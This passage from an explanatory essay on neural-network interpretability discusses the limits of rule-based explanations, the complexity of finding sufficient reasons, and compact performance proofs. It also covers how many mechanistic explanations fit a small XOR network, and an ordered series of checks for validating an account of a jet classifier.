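The weak point is that "expert system" means different things in the third and fourth steps. In the third, it covers every possible set of readable rules. The evidence for the fourth comes from systems that people actually built, mostly by interviewing specialists. Their failure shows that specialists could not state good enough rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", which Cheng quotes, explains this failure well. But studying a network's internal activity doesn't depend on what specialists can tell.

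The second step is also a strong claim. Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value, and most scientists want only a partial explanation. Even if no set of rules can cover every input, the value need not lie in what the rules miss, because they might miss only the model's mistakes.

An explanation doesn't have to be a list of rules. A formula can describe something continuous exactly, as $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ does for every point on a circle. This is a counterexample to Cheng's argument that some information must always be lost because words, logic and formulas are discrete while a network's workings are continuous. People can also learn from examples, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's puzzles. Cheng makes a similar point with an ancient Chinese story about Cook Ding, who learned to carve an ox through long practice and could not have put his skill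 into words. Practice can teach people things that no manual contains, but it doesn't produce reasoning that others can check.

Nguyen (2026) makes a more defensible claim in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, that a network's computations may have no succinct description people could understand. This could be true of some things a model has learned and false of others. We can find out only by looking for such descriptions and measuring how much they leave out.

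### How hard it is to find an explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can take too long. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study this problem for a simple kind of explanation called a sufficient reason, a set of inputs that determines the model's output whatever the other inputs are. A local sufficient reason does this for one case, and a global one for all cases.

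Suppose an alarm sounds if it detects smoke or heat, whether or not the door is open. When there is both smoke and heat, either one is a sufficient local reason for the alarm. The smallest global reason is the pair, because smoke and heat together determine whether the alarm sounds in every case.

The time needed to find the smallest sufficient reason depends on the model:

| Model | For one case | For all cases |
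|---|---|---|
| Linear model (a weighted sum compared with a threshold) | Easy | Hard |
| Decision tree (a branching series of questions) | Hard | Easy |
| Neural network | Very hard | Hard |

A problem is "easy" if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. Computer scientists know of no such method for the "hard" problems, and most believe that none exists. The "very hard" problem would probably still take too long to solve even with a tool that solved hard problems instantly.

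Explaining one decision can be harder than explaining all of them, because there is only one minimal global reason, the set of every input that ever makes a difference, while a single decision can have a huge number of minimal reasons. Suppose a model outputs yes if at least ten of its 20 inputs are yes. When all 20 are yes, any ten of them are enough, so this one decision has 184,756 equally short explanations.

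A global reason that must hold without exception often includes nearly every input, which makes it useless as a summary. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore allows it to hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. There can then be many minimal global reasons, but one is easy to find for any model that runs reasonably fast, given a fixed dataset. A program can start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time for as long as the reason still holds with the chosen probability.

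This method can fail when explaining a single case. Suppose an alarm sounds when there is smoke, unless it is in test mode, and all four combinations of smoke and test mode are equally likely. We want to explain why it stayed silent when there was smoke and it was in test mode. If we know neither fact, the chance of silence is 75%. Knowing only that there was smoke lowers the chance to 50%, and also knowing that the alarm was in test mode raises it to 100%. Because an extra fact can make a local explanation worse, a search that removes one input at a time can stop too early. Bassan and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the average over all cases.

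These results measure how long a computer takes to find an explanation, not how long the explanation is. Rao shows that a single number can describe a smooth function well enough in a small region, so local explanations can be very short even when other kinds are slow to find. Sufficient reasons also leave out a lot. A physicist who learned that 40 particular pixels are enough to determine a jet's classification would still not know how the network uses them.

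### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) measures how much of a model an explanation covers by using the explanation to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy. Running the model on every input would prove this without any understanding of the model, but that takes a very long time. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof.

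The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These models attend more to larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. The table shows three of the team's 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy, with results averaged over the 151 models.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
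|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs all 16.8 million inputs | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate roles of attention and copying | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations because it only checks sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the model gets the relevant ones right, it also gets the other sequences right. The third proof takes even fewer operations because it treats all sufficiently small numbers alike.

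The models are actually right 99.9% of the time, so the drop to 70.2% comes from gaps in the explanation. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. If ten leftover effects each shift a result up or down by 0.1, they will usually mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case errors can grow so quickly from one part of the model to the next that the guarantee becomes worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel in practice.

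They had to design their proofs by hand for this one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The proof describes each neuron by the feature that affects it most and counts the effects of all other features as error. In a small model that writes children's stories, the top feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron, on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid overlapping features raised this to 60%, and it still reconstructed the model's activity almost as accurately.

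In one layer, the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron. This preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered with a standard crosscoder, and 63% with one trained to avoid overlaps. They could still prove useful bounds only within single layers, because the errors across a whole model were too large to guarantee anything. Proof length is a promising measure of understanding, but so far it gives useful guarantees only for tiny models.

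### Many accounts of one small network

An explanation can be proven accurate without being the only one that fits. For example, "exclusive or" is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the right answer in all four cases, but through different intermediate steps.

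In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on this task. The network was small enough for them to test every part of it alone, and 85 different parts gave all the right answers. For each of these 85 parts, they then looked for ways to read the units as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", while still fitting the units' activity. They found 45,543 readings in total, or about 536 per part.

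They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two recipes for computing exclusive or (XOR) and searching the network for units that matched the intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if changing them had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each recipe.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

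These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Two readings count as different even if they disagree about only one unit, and the whole network may not rely on a part that can do the task alone. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks, and real models handle far more. But size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, just the last few layers contained 3,209 parts that worked equally well.

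Whether it matters that two explanations differ depends on the purpose. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Explanations of a network are less safe to interchange. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree completely about new data. Someone with two explanations should therefore test them on cases where their predictions differ.

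### An order of checks

Suppose our physicist's finished account of the jet classifier is that it gives high scores to jets whose energy falls into two clumps. She can test this account with several checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

She should first check how well her account matches the network on new data. She writes down an exact rule for "two clumps", applies it to jets she didn't use to develop it, and counts how often it ranks pairs of jets in the same order as the network. This rules out an account that fits only the examples she looked at. She should include unusual jets, because the evolved rules for diagnosing breast cancer disagreed with their network most obviously on patients with extreme measurements.

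Next, she intervenes on the model. If the account is right, weakening the direction that stands for "two clumps" should lower the scores of two-clump jets more than an equally large change in a random direction does. This test rules out features that the network contains but doesn't use. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires explanations of a network's mechanisms to make testable predictions, and she should write down her predictions before running the test. Even if the intervention succeeds, other accounts could still be right, since all 159 matches in the exclusive-or network passed this kind of test.

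The third check is to run the same method on a network with random parameters. If the method finds an equally convincing "two clumps" direction there, the pattern comes from the jet images or the method, and she has learned nothing about what training added. Label scores for sparse autoencoder features failed this check.

She should then test the method on a model with a planted answer. She could train a network on artificial jets whose labels follow a rule she has chosen, and see whether the method recovers it. This rules out methods that produce a plausible story whatever the model does. The secret words were also planted answers, and most of the verbalizers' descriptions missed them. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a planted rule is usually simpler than what a network learns by itself.

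For the fifth check, half of a group of people read the account and study some scored jets, while the other half spend the same time on the jets alone. Both halves then predict the network's scores for new jets. If those who read the account do no better, it may be true but hasn't helped anyone understand the model. This rules out explanations that only feel clear, like the chains of thought whose readers did barely better than chance at picking out the sentence that mattered. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sufficient reasons, and reasons that show what would change a prediction, helped people predict a model's outputs more than importance scores did.

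Finally, if she wants to learn about jets rather than about the network, she needs to test the two-clump rule on real collisions. She could use events in which other particles reveal that a W boson was present. This would rule out the possibility that the rule describes the network accurately but reflects the simulator's mistakes, or a shortcut like the ones in the hip X-rays.

An account can fail the first check and still pass this last one. The gravity formula's predictions differed from those of the network it came from because the formula was more accurate, so an astronomer would be right to keep it. In mathematics, a proof replaces the experiment, because even a large collection of data can support a false conjecture, as happened with the knots.
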